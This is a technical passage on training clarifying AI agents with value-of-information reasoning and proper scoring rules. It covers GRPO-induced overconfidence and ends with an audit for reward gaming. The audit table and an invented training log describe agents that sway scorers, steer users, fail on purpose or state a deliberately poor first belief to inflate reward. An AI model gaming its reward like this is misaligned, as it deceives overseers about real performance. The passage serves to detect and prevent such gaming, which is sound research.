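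Better user simulators are hard to build. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic users. Four models fine-tuned to imitate people did no better than the general ones. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to correct the differences they had found between simulated and human users, some features moved closer to human behavior, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 50-task test. They recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a separate set, with different users and tasks, to test it.

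## Check that belief leads to useful questions and sound action

With a protected record of the user's intent, a strictly proper score rewards an agent for finding out what the user wants. But the agent may still ask about details that don't affect the task, wasting the user's time. It may also detect its own uncertainty and act anyway.

### Questions whose answers change nothing

Suppose the recorded intent is "Send Sam Ortiz the March report for the audit." The agent has already identified the report. It estimates an 80% chance that the user means Sam Ortiz rather than the other Sam, and rates the audit and a board meeting as equally likely purposes for the report. The email would be the same for both purposes.

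Asking about the purpose has an information gain of 1 bit, and asking about the recipient has only 0.72 bits. A reward for information therefore favors the question that can't affect what the agent does. The value of information, a measure from decision theory, ranks the two questions the other way. It is the improvement that the agent can expect in its result if it hears the answer before acting. Let G(d, i) be the task reward for action d when the true intent is i. The best result that an agent with belief p can expect is

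V(p) = max over d of Σ p(i) G(d, i)

If p_a is the belief after answer a, the value of the question is

Σ P(a) V(p_a) − V(p)

With a reward of 1 for sending the report to the right person, the two questions compare as follows.

| Question | Information gain | Success after the answer | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Is it for the audit or the board?" | 1 bit | 80% | 0 |
| "Which Sam?" | 0.72 bits | 100% | 0.2 |

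This is DeGroot's measure again, with V as the convex function, so it is never negative. But V is linear wherever the best action stays the same, so an answer that only moves the belief within such a region has no value. Information gain rewards any answer that can change the belief, because entropy has no linear regions.

### REVOIR: ask only if the answer is worth the trouble

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built REVOIR, an assistant that estimates this value before each question and needs no training. In their question-answering tests, a language model proposes five readings of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five questions, simulates how a user with each reading would reply, and estimates how good its answer would be after that reply. REVOIR asks the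 best question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the burden on the user, beats answering now. The penalty is zero for messages within a word budget and then rises with length, reaching 1 at twice the budget.

Information gain is a special case of this method. It is the value of information to an agent whose only task is to report its belief. If the task reward G is replaced by log b(i), where b(i) is the probability the agent assigns to the true intent, the expected reward for acting becomes −H(b). When asking carries no penalty and acting reveals nothing, the advantage of asking over acting then equals the expected fall in entropy.

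Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used this to build a variant, REIGN, that pursues information gain but keeps the same beliefs and costs. They compared the two on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, where a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the results with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Word budget (agent, user) | REVOIR: questions | REVOIR: score | REIGN: questions | REIGN: score |
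| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 50 | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| 200, 100 | 4.0 | 0.544 | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| 300, 150 | 5.2 | 0.550 | 8.2 | 0.529 |

REIGN kept asking questions without giving better answers. The differences in score are small for a test of 380 examples, though even a model that saw the correct answer and rephrased it scored only 0.62. The difference in the number of questions is clearer. When users could correct a wrong answer, REIGN's best score was slightly higher than REVOIR's (0.58 vs. 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. Pursuing information gain may therefore be reasonable when the user doesn't mind answering.

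On ADAPT, a set of simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. That comparison doesn't include REIGN, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from valuing questions by their effect on the task.

REVOIR evaluates only one question ahead, so it would assign no value to "Is it the same Sam as last time?", which helps only if the agent then asks who that was. More general reasoning didn't solve this problem either, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings.

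The method in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands from the user. Across four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility where questions demanded a lot of effort.

### Build usefulness into the training reward

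REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues make these calculations while the agent is in use. A designer can also build the same preference into the agent's reward during training.

The simplest way is to charge for each question. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, plus α per bit of information, minus a cost c per question. The agent should ask which Sam and skip the question about the purpose, which requires

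α < c < 0.2 + 0.72α

With α = 1, any penalty per question that deters the useless question also deters the useful one. With α = 0.1, any penalty between 0.10 and 0.27 deters only the useless question. A penalty per question can therefore separate the two only if the designer keeps the reward for information small relative to the task reward.

The penalty for asking a question has to go into the reward for the whole conversation, where the agent can avoid it by not asking. In CIGAsk, Li and colleagues compare each question's information reward with the mean for its training group. Subtracting the same penalty from each of those rewards would lower the mean by the same amount, so the differences from the mean would not change.

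Another option is a task-weighted score, which gives a belief the task reward that its best action would earn:

S(b, i) = G(d*(b), i)

Here d*(b) is the best action for an agent that holds belief b. For an honest agent, the expected rise in this score equals the value of information. Like the zero-one score, this score is proper but not strictly proper, so an exaggerated belief that leads to the same email gets the same score. Adding a log score with a small weight restores the penalty for exaggeration.

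A task-weighted score requires the designer to know how well each action serves each intent. *From Questions to Decisions*, a benchmark from November 2026, makes this possible by posing each task as an optimization problem, and a solver computes exactly how much each missing fact can change the best decision. Where this calculation isn't possible, the designer can at least delete irrelevant details from the recorded intent. For example, once the designer deletes "for the audit", the agent earns no reward for asking about the purpose.

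### CIGAsk's bonus for asking at the right time

At the end of a conversation, CIGAsk gives the agent a bonus or penalty that depends on whether human annotators labeled the request ambiguous and on whether the agent asked anything:

| | Agent asked | Agent didn't ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ambiguous request** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear request** | −0.3 | 0 |

The agent gains 0.6 by asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 by asking about a clear one. If it thinks a request is ambiguous with probability p, the bonus alone makes asking worthwhile when p is above 1/3.

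Li and colleagues removed the bonus and the information reward in turn while training Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, the questions about financial tables:

| Extra rewards | F1 | Ambiguous requests clarified | Clear requests clarified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

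Without the bonus, clarification of ambiguous requests fell from 87.3% to 17.1%, probably in large part because of how CIGAsk normalizes its rewards. It compares questions only with other questions, so the average question gets an information advantage of zero. Training then favors good questions over bad ones but gives the agent no net push toward asking. The bonus supplies that push, but it doesn't depend on what the agent asks, so the designer still needs the information reward to make the question useful. In a smaller 3B model trained without the information reward, the answers that followed a question had an F1 near zero.

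The bonus also made the agent ask about many clear requests. Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so at these rates about 60% of the conversations in which the agent asks a question start from a clear request. But with the same method, Gemma-2-9B clarified 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

An ambiguity label is also a crude substitute for the value of information. A request can have two meanings that call for the same action, and a reward based on the label would still encourage the agent to ask which one the user meant. For data without labels, Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much the meaning varies across sampled responses.

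### Agents that guess while they know they are unsure

An agent can also ask good questions, form an accurate belief and then ignore it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied language models moving through text-based grid worlds. They found that the models often represented the state of the world and the value of each action more reliably than their behavior suggested.

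Sin and colleagues measured how often this leads to guessing. They tested three vision-language models on games and simulated household tasks that require gathering evidence before answering. They instructed the models to answer only once the evidence identified the answer, and before each action the models listed the answers they still considered possible. Untrained models answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still had several answers, depending on the model and the benchmark.

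A belief score doesn't discourage the agent from guessing too early. In the cups game, the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, so the cylinder it is looking for must be under cup 2 or cup 4. If it writes "cups 2, 4" and then guesses cup 4, its stated belief is perfect. A reward for the final answer favors lifting another cup on average, but a guess still gets the full reward half the time.

### Score the action against the evidence

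Sin and colleagues' solution, published in November 2026, is Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB). The simulator knows the rules that connect the hidden answer to what the agent sees, so it can compute the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule warrants:

b(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) × Π p(oₛ | θ, actions so far)

Here θ is a possible answer, p₀ is its starting probability, and oₛ is the observation at step s. In the cups game, cups 2 and 4 each have a posterior probability of 0.5.

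A teacher program uses this posterior to look ahead and compare the value of answering now with the value of gathering more evidence. The agent's reward is the log of the probability that the teacher would take the same action. Sin and colleagues also tested an optional term that scores the agent's list of possible answers. For four possible turns in the cups game, the scores are:

| Stated belief | Action | Action score | Optional belief score | Judge who sees the answer |
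| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cups 2, 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0 | −0.07 | 1/2 |
| All cups | Lift cup 2 | 0 | −2.64 | 1/4 |
| Cups 2, 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | −0.07 | 1/2 |
| Cup 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | −9.92 | 1 or 0 |

The judge compares the claim with the hidden answer, not with the evidence, so it rewards the unsupported claim "cup 4" whenever that guess happens to be correct. The action score for guessing cup 4 is −7.42 wherever the cylinder is.

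Scoring against the exact posterior immediately gives the average score that a strictly proper rule that scores against the truth reaches only over many games. Luck then no longer decides which output in a group scores highest, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't reward overconfidence.

After training, the models answered on 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list was still open. Their average accuracy across three benchmarks, two of which they had not seen in training, rose by 17.1 percentage points. GRPO with a reward for the final answer lowered average accuracy by 1 point.

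#### Why scoring the action was enough

Sin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with each part of the reward, using a smaller training sample than in their main runs. The table gives accuracy.

| Reward | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds (unseen) | RoboQuest (unseen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Belief score only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Action score only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
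| Both | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

The belief score alone didn't help, and adding it to the action score made the model worse on unseen tasks. The belief-only run lacked a filter that removes turns with bad actions, so its result doesn't fully isolate the effect of the belief score.

The model trained with both scores seems to have relied too heavily on its list. When its list named a single answer on HiddenGames, the model gave that answer 98% of the time if the evidence supported it and 95% of the time if the evidence still allowed several. The model trained only on actions did so 83% and 44% of the time in those two cases, so it had apparently learned some caution about its own stated belief.

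This doesn't show that belief scores are useless for a clarifying agent. The lists contained no probabilities, and RLVB's action score depends on an exact belief even though it ignores the one the agent writes. RLVB also taught the models little about how to find evidence. The trained models chose the most informative action about as often as the untrained ones (40% against 37% on HiddenGames). An uninformative step typically lowered the reward by only about 0.2, while guessing in the cups game lowered it by 7.42. A clarifying agent trained this way might learn to keep asking until it knew enough without learning to ask better questions, so it would still need a reward for gaining information.

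Errors in a belief also do more harm when the agent acts on it. The share of episodes in which the models had enough evidence but answered wrongly rose from 2–4% to 10–15%, largely because they misread what they saw. The trained models also ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 7% before training. Nearly all of these episodes were in MineSweeper, where the models kept taking steps that revealed nothing.

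The designer can compute the exact posterior only when they know the probability of every observation. That is feasible for a clarifying agent with a fixed list of intents and a scripted user. With free-text replies, the designer has to estimate the posterior, and the policy could learn to exploit the estimator's errors.

### Agent-BRACE: make the policy read the belief

Another way to connect belief and action is to limit what the agent can act on besides its beliefs. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two models. One maintains a list of claims about the world, each with a certainty label from "confirmed" down to "unknown". The other chooses actions using the goal, this list and the latest observation, without access to the rest of the history.

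The acting model and the belief model were trained together on text adventure games. The acting model was rewarded for success. The belief model's reward combined success, a judge model's grades for accuracy and consistency, and a bonus for using a variety of certainty labels. With Qwen2.5-3B, success averaged 72.8% across three kinds of game, compared with 58.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-4B, the averages were 79.3% and 74.0%.

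Freezing the belief model lowered success by more than 20 points with both the 3B and 4B models. The acting model relies on the belief model here, so the belief model has to improve. This is compatible with freezing an estimator that only computes the reward, because the policy doesn't use that estimator's output when choosing actions. Training the belief model on success alone, without grading its beliefs, lowered success by 1.5 points with the 3B model and 18.5 with the 4B model.

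The certainty labels became more accurate as a game went on, with the average squared error per claim falling from 0.40 to 0.28. That is still worse than 0.25, the error from assigning every claim a probability of 0.5. Part of the error may come from the conversion to numbers, which treats "unknown" as a probability of 0.

The judge in Agent-BRACE is given the true state of the game, so it has the weakness that Sin and colleagues describe. Sin and colleagues trained their own models with a similar judge and found that 56% to 83% of the answers came too early. Accuracy still rose by an average of 7.9 points over the untrained models, so imperfect grading of beliefs can help.

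### Why rewarding only the outcome can suppress questions

Rewarding an agent only for success, and not for its beliefs, can stop it from learning either to ask questions or to use the answers, as Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. If the agent doesn't update its belief properly, it gains little from a good question, so training does little to reinforce asking one. It then keeps asking poor questions, which give it too little evidence to learn to update.

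They tested the first half of this loop by keeping the agent's questions the same and giving the replies to a better reasoner. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with success, so the agent's weak updating had made its questions look less useful than they were.

They also tested whether trained agents use the answers. In MediQ, an agent questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. Zou and colleagues replaced every reply with "Unknown":

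| Agent | Accuracy with real replies | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After outcome-only training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

Training made the agent much more accurate but halved its dependence on the patient's replies. It had learned to make better guesses from the opening description and to stick to them.

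Zou and colleagues also prove that escape from this state is slow. Let I measure how much the agent's questions would teach an ideal reasoner, and C how much the agent's own belief in the truth rises. When both are small, one training step with learning rate η changes them by at most about

change in I ≤ η k₁ C

change in C ≤ η (k₂ I + k₃ C)

where the k's are constants. If the agent barely updates its belief, its questions can barely improve. The result rests on several assumptions about how rewards respond to beliefs, and it gives upper limits on progress, so it doesn't prove that an agent can never escape.

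The remedy, AReW, labels each question +1 if it brought new evidence and −1 if it didn't. It labels each belief update by whether the agent's stated confidence in the true answer rose or fell. Training then shifts credit within a conversation from the negative steps to the positive ones. In a conversation with two useful questions and three useless ones, each useful question gains λ/2 in advantage and each useless one loses λ/3, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

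On a task where Qwen2.5-7B had to infer a user's preferences, success rose from 18.3% with outcome-only training to 32.0% when AReW labeled only the questions, and to 80.3% when it labeled belief updates too. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain, since success was 40.0% when Zou and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the labels but 65.0% when they flipped 20%. With half the labels flipped, which makes them pure noise, success was still 30.3%.

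The labels for belief updates also don't reflect how much the confidence changed. This can favor a jump to near-certainty in the likelier answer, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation can. The change in log score would penalize that jump.

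## Train with the reward and audit it for gaming

A model trained on a strictly proper score can still end up miscalibrated. Honest reports get the highest reward on average under such a score, but training works from samples, and the algorithm alters the rewards before using them.

### Noise from single outcomes

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a language model to predict, from the state of an American football game, whether the team with the ball would win. Scoring each forecast against the game's result with the Brier score made calibration worse, and they give two reasons. Each result is a single draw from the probability the model should learn, so the reward is noisy and pulls the forecast towards whatever happened. The model also reasoned in writing before giving its number, and training on the number made the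 reasoning incoherent.

An example shows how strong the noise is. Suppose 70% of the users who send a certain request want the March report. In a training group, one output gives March a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.8, and the loss is the squared error of that probability.

| Scored against | Loss for 0.7 | Loss for 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user who wants March (70% of users) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
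| A user who wants June (30%) | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Average over users | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| The known rate of 0.7 | 0 | 0.01 |

The honest output is better by 0.01 on average but worse for seven users in ten. It takes about 84 users for that average advantage to equal the typical error in measuring it. When scored against the known rate, the honest output is better by 0.01 every time.

This is the first remedy that Singh and colleagues propose. They replace the game's result with an empirical win rate, the share of past games in a similar state that the team went on to win. They also prevent training from updating the reasoning, either by having the model give its forecast directly or by masking the gradient on the reasoning. With direct prediction, their 7B model became as well calibrated as the betting market. With masking, the model's reasoning still led to its forecast.

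For a clarifying agent, the equivalent of a win rate is how often users who made the same request and gave similar replies had each intent. With a fixed list of intents and a scripted user, the designer can calculate this rate exactly, as Sin and colleagues do with their posterior. Otherwise the designer has to group similar conversations, and groups that are too broad would teach the agent to ignore details in the replies.

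But noise can't be the whole explanation, because it averages out over enough users. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also scored a model's forecasts against single real-world outcomes, and the model's Brier score improved by 27% while its calibration error halved. Whether noisy outcomes do lasting damage seems to depend on the training algorithm.

### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

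In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) compared algorithms on the same task, learning to predict the probability of a yes/no outcome from single observed outcomes, with the log score as the reward. Their synthetic test used 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of yes, and a minimal model that picked one of 99 probabilities. In a second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell, using data from real experiments.

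| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO compares each output's reward with the mean reward of the other outputs, and PPO compares it with a learned prediction of the reward. Unlike GRPO, neither divides by the group's standard deviation. In the synthetic test, GRPO pushed the forecast to 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy barely differed between algorithms, so a designer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

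As shown earlier, this happens because the division can make a small win count as much as a heavy loss. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. So if 70% of users want March, training favors the higher probability for March, even when the choice is between 0.9 and 0.99.

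In a larger group, the size of the differences matters again, but the division still changes how much each kind of user counts. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out the result for any number of outcomes. If σ_k is the standard deviation of the group's scores when intent k is the true one, then for large groups training aims for a belief in which

probability of k ∝ (true probability of k) / σ_k

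leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the outputs all give March a probability near 0.8. When the user wants March, their scores differ little. When the user wants June, the scores differ much more, because the penalty for a confident error is steep. So σ is larger for June, and the users who want June count for less.

With two intents and outputs that are close together, this simplifies to the following rule for every smooth, strictly proper score:

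odds that training aims for = true odds × odds currently stated

If 70% of users want March, the policy never reaches a point where it should stop:

| Probability currently stated | Probability that training aims for |
| --- | --- |
| 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 0.700 | 0.845 |
| 0.845 | 0.927 |
| 0.927 | 0.967 |

This matches the extremes in the synthetic test. Bereket and Leskovec found the same feedback loop when they estimated the advantages numerically. There was almost no bias while the policy's forecasts were evenly spread, but the bias grew as the policy became confident. The pattern was similar with the Brier score.

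Ye and colleagues show that, with more than two intents, the division can cause overconfidence, flatten a belief, or move probability from one outcome to another. In practice they saw overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search the news and forecast events, with and without the division. The division made both the Brier and log scores progressively worse, whichever of the two served as the reward, and left accuracy about the same.

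The fix is to subtract the group's mean and skip the division. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G for a group of G outputs, so its direction doesn't change. Their proof holds the evidence fixed, so it covers how the agent reports its belief but not which questions it asks. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues had already dropped the division when they trained a 14B forecaster in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

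### Train the belief directly and the questions by reinforcement

When the designer knows the true intent, they can train the agent's belief as an ordinary prediction, using the scoring rule as a supervised loss instead of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is still necessary for the questions, because the intent doesn't reveal how the user would have answered a question the agent never asked. *Narrow Decision Models* makes the same distinction with an example from a legal office, where sending a document to one department shows whether that choice was right, but not which other department would have been right.

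A training step could then go as follows:

1. The designer draws an intent, and the agent talks to a simulated user who has it.
2. After each turn, the model assigns a probability to every intent on the list.
3. A supervised update lowers the loss of those probabilities against the true intent, without changing how the agent writes questions.
4. A frozen estimator scores how much each reply helped, and reinforcement learning updates only the text of the questions.

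A suitable loss for step 3, summed over the turns t, is

Σₜ [ −ln bₜ(i) + Σⱼ (bₜ(j) − 1[j = i])² ]

This is the sum of the log score and the Brier score, both written as losses. *Narrow Decision Models* and *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) both use this combination for models that choose from a list of options. When the text lacks the evidence to answer, Gan and colleagues train the model towards equal probabilities. For a clarifying agent, the designer could delete the user's replies from some conversations and train the belief towards the frequencies the intents have before any question is asked.

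#### Direct losses against sampled rewards

Several projects in 2026 have instead used sampled rewards to train models to put calibrated probabilities on a list of options. They follow TypeSafe, a company that says it trained its model Jev by "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but hasn't published the method. One open-source version uses the reward mentioned earlier, correct minus stated probability. It samples an option a from the model's probabilities p and gives c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not. The link to the Brier score takes one line to derive:

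Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²

The left side is the average reinforcement-learning update, and the right side is half the negative gradient of the Brier loss. The step from left to right uses p_a ∇ log p_a = ∇p_a.

The two methods differ in noise. Suppose the user wants March, and the model gives March 0.7 and June 0.3. If the model samples March, the update raises March's logit (the raw score behind its probability) by 0.09 times the learning rate. If it samples June, the update raises March's logit by 0.21 times the learning rate. The average is 0.126 times the learning rate, and half the Brier gradient gives this same update every time without sampling. *Narrow Decision Models* therefore uses the direct loss whenever it has labels. The derivation also requires the model to pick its option at random from the same probabilities that the reward uses.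 It doesn't apply to a language model that writes "70%" as text, because that model samples the number and not the option.

*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) compares direct and sampled training on the same data. The models were encoders, which read text but don't generate it, and they answered multiple-choice questions about biomedical texts. Deka tested the sampled-reward recipe of Laya, an open-source model. The recipe adds random noise to the logits, rewards the noisy versions that score best, and combines this with the log loss. In the table, accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100. The columns show results for two ways of attaching an answer layer to the same encoder.

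| Training method | Cross-encoder layer | Layer that keeps search scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Proper scores as a direct loss | 70.7 | 68.5 |
| Sampled reward, as released | 67.7 | 65.3 |
| Sampled reward, leave-one-out mean and no division | 69.2 | 67.8 |

Most of the deficit came from dividing by the standard deviation, here computed across a whole batch. This made the reward term 3.6 to 15 times too large, so it outweighed the log loss. With that corrected, the sampled reward nearly caught up.

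Direct training didn't clearly improve calibration. With the layer that keeps search scores, calibration error was 7.0% for the released recipe and 9.3% for training on the log loss. Deka then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a number fitted on separate data, and every method's error fell to between 3.6% and 4.4%. So the direct loss is simpler and less noisy when the intent is known, but the belief still needs calibrating on fresh conversations. A correction fitted on simulated users may not suit real ones. In *Narrow Decision Models*, scaling cut the calibration error from 0.188 to 0.033 on similar data, but the same correction nearly doubled the log loss on one public dataset.

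### Audit the trained agent

Whichever method trains the belief, the agent still earns a reward for its questions and might game that reward. Before training starts, the designer should set aside users and requests for the audit and decide which audit results will count as alarming.

The audit also needs controls. *Narrow Decision Models* also runs its mechanism tests on deliberately broken versions of the model, which have to fail. For a clarifying agent, the designer could write a script that always reports 0.97 without asking anything, and check that the audit catches it. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used calibration rewards to train agents in text-based household tasks to state, at each step, the probability that they would eventually succeed. As a control, Hathidara trained one more agent with a reward only for writing the number in the right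 format. For the first few steps, AUROC, the chance that a step from a successful attempt has higher confidence than one from a failed attempt, rose by 0.05 to 0.10 with the calibration rewards and by 0.02 with the format reward alone. Some of the apparent gain may therefore need no calibration reward.

In the last column of the table below, "argument" means the test follows from the reasoning in this and earlier sections, not from a published experiment.

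| Gaming route or fault | Symptom | Test | Alarming reading | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence from noise or GRPO's division | Confidence rises and accuracy doesn't | Calibration and accuracy on held-out users | The gap between confidence and accuracy widens | Ye and colleagues |
| Text that sways the scorer | Reward rises and task success doesn't | Rescore saved conversations with an estimator unseen in training | Only the training scorer shows a gain | Adapted from Ye and colleagues |
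| Invented replies or unsupported certainty | Certainty rises after uninformative replies | Run with the replies removed | Beliefs become nearly as certain as with replies | Zou and colleagues |
| Phrasing that makes any recorded goal likelier | Reward rises after vague exchanges | Rescore against a swapped intent | The average reward is above zero | Argument |
| Steering the user | Most users end up with the same intent | Rerun with a user who has another intent | The final belief stays the same | Argument |
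| A low first belief | Early beliefs get worse during training | Compare first-turn beliefs with an outside prior | The first belief scores below the prior | Argument |
| Asking in order to earn the reward | Conversations get longer | Question rates on clear and ambiguous requests | The rate on clear requests rises too | Li and colleagues |
| Failing on purpose | Many answers have a confidence near 0 | Abstentions by difficulty | They are concentrated on hard requests | Tan and colleagues |
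| Swings in belief, when only increases earn a reward | Probabilities rise and fall repeatedly | Compare the sum of increases with the net change | The ratio grows during training | Argument |
| Habits that suit only the simulator | Results depend on the simulator | Trial with human users | Success or calibration is much worse with people | Seshadri and colleagues |

#### Held-out users and a second estimator

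Held-out users should differ from the training users in their habits, not just in their names and reports. If 80% of the training users want March, half of the held-out users should. The designer can then split the agent's Brier loss into a part that measures calibration and a part that measures how well its beliefs distinguish one case from another. Ye and colleagues did this and found that GRPO's division had mainly damaged calibration. If the agent reports 90% confidence and is right 82% of the time, the gap is more than five standard errors with 400 conversations but less than two with 40.

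The second estimator should come from a different model family, because a copy of the policy may respond to the same tricks. Ye and colleagues ran a test worth copying. They saved the articles their agent found before and after training and gave both sets to other models, which made forecasts without searching. Two models that had no part in the training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had Brier losses 0.012 and 0.011 lower with the trained agent's articles than with the untrained agent's. When the trained and untrained agents used the same articles, the trained agent's forecasts were better by about 0.06. So training had improved the search a little and the forecasting much more. A clarifying agent can be tested in the same way, by giving an outside model saved conversations from before and after training and comparing how well it identifies the user's intent.

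#### Missing replies and swapped intents

The simulated user can answer every question with "I can't say", which removes the information in its replies. An honest agent should then finish with roughly the belief it started with. A test of this kind showed that Zou and colleagues' medical agent relied little on the patient's replies. Gan and colleagues' measure suits this test. It is the probability that a model is more confident on an item with the key evidence than on one without it. Their model scored 0.94, and 0.5 would mean that confidence is unrelated to the evidence.

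The swapped-intent test has an exact threshold. The designer keeps the conversation, draws a new intent at random from the prior p, and recalculates the reward for moving from p to the agent's final belief b. The average is

Σ p(j) log₂ (b(j) / p(j)) = −KL(p‖b)

which can't be positive. When the reward is the likelihood of a written goal, the designer swaps in other recorded goals that fit the same request. A positive average then suggests that the conversation makes the designer's phrasing more likely whatever the user wants. The threshold is only approximate in this case, because the scorer's initial probabilities may not match how often each goal occurs.

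Rescoring can't detect steering, because the user has already given in. To detect it, the designer has to rerun the request with a simulated user who wants something else and is about as compliant as real people. Wan and colleagues' entropy-trained teacher would probably have failed this test.

#### First beliefs, turn counts and people

The outside prior can be the known frequencies of the simulated intents or the prediction of a frozen model given only the request. If the agent's first belief scores somewhat below the prior, it may just be a poor forecast. If the gap grows during training while the final beliefs stay good, the agent has probably learned to give a poor first belief on purpose.

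Confidence can also rise just because the conversation is getting longer. In Hathidara's tests on recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the step number and output length had AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 in three environments. The trained agent's confidence had AUROCs of 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850, beating that predictor in only one environment. A clarifying agent's beliefs should beat a rule that raises confidence by a fixed amount every turn. Comparing conversations about the same request at the same turn removes most of the effect of length.

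Human trials come last because they are slow and expensive. With 200 participants and a stated confidence of 90%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a trial can detect a serious problem overall but not within small groups of users. Since Seshadri and colleagues found larger gaps for some dialects, the designer should recruit enough speakers of each dialect to check each group separately. Someone other than the agent should ask each participant afterwards what they wanted.

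### A worked diagnosis

The following training log is invented. An agent handles requests to "send Sam the report". Half of the users want the March report and half want the June report. Whichever report they want, 70% mean Sam Ortiz. The prior belief is therefore 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, with an entropy of 1.88 bits. The agent states its own first belief and trains with standard GRPO. Its reward is the rise in log score from that first belief to its last. The designer audits 1,000 held-out conversations at each checkpoint.

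| Reading | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information reward (bits) | 0.49 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 2.59 |
| Correct report sent to the correct Sam | 52% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Average confidence in the likeliest intent | 52% | 82% | 91% | 97% |
| Log score of the first belief | −1.88 | −1.88 | −2.40 | −3.40 |
| Log score of the last belief | −1.39 | −0.53 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
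| Gain measured by a second estimator (bits) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Reward with replies removed (bits) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Clear requests that the agent asks about | 7% | 8% | 9% | 8% |

The agent really improves up to step 200. The reward, the success rate and the second estimator's gain all rise, and confidence matches success.

After step 200, the reward nearly doubles while success and the second estimator's gain stay flat, so the extra reward doesn't come from gaining information. By step 600, the reward is higher than an honest agent could earn, because the whole request contains only 1.88 bits of uncertainty.

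The designer next checks whether the extra reward comes from the first belief or the last. Between steps 200 and 600, the reward grew by 1.24 bits. The first belief's score fell by 1.52 bits, which raised the reward by that amount, and the last belief's score fell by 0.28 bits, which lowered it by that amount. So the agent has learned to start with a belief that scores poorly. The run without replies supports this, since the agent earns 1.5 bits there despite learning nothing. Invented replies could also produce that reward, but the agent's final beliefs in that run stay close to the prior, which rules them out. The fix is to start every conversation from the known prior of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15.

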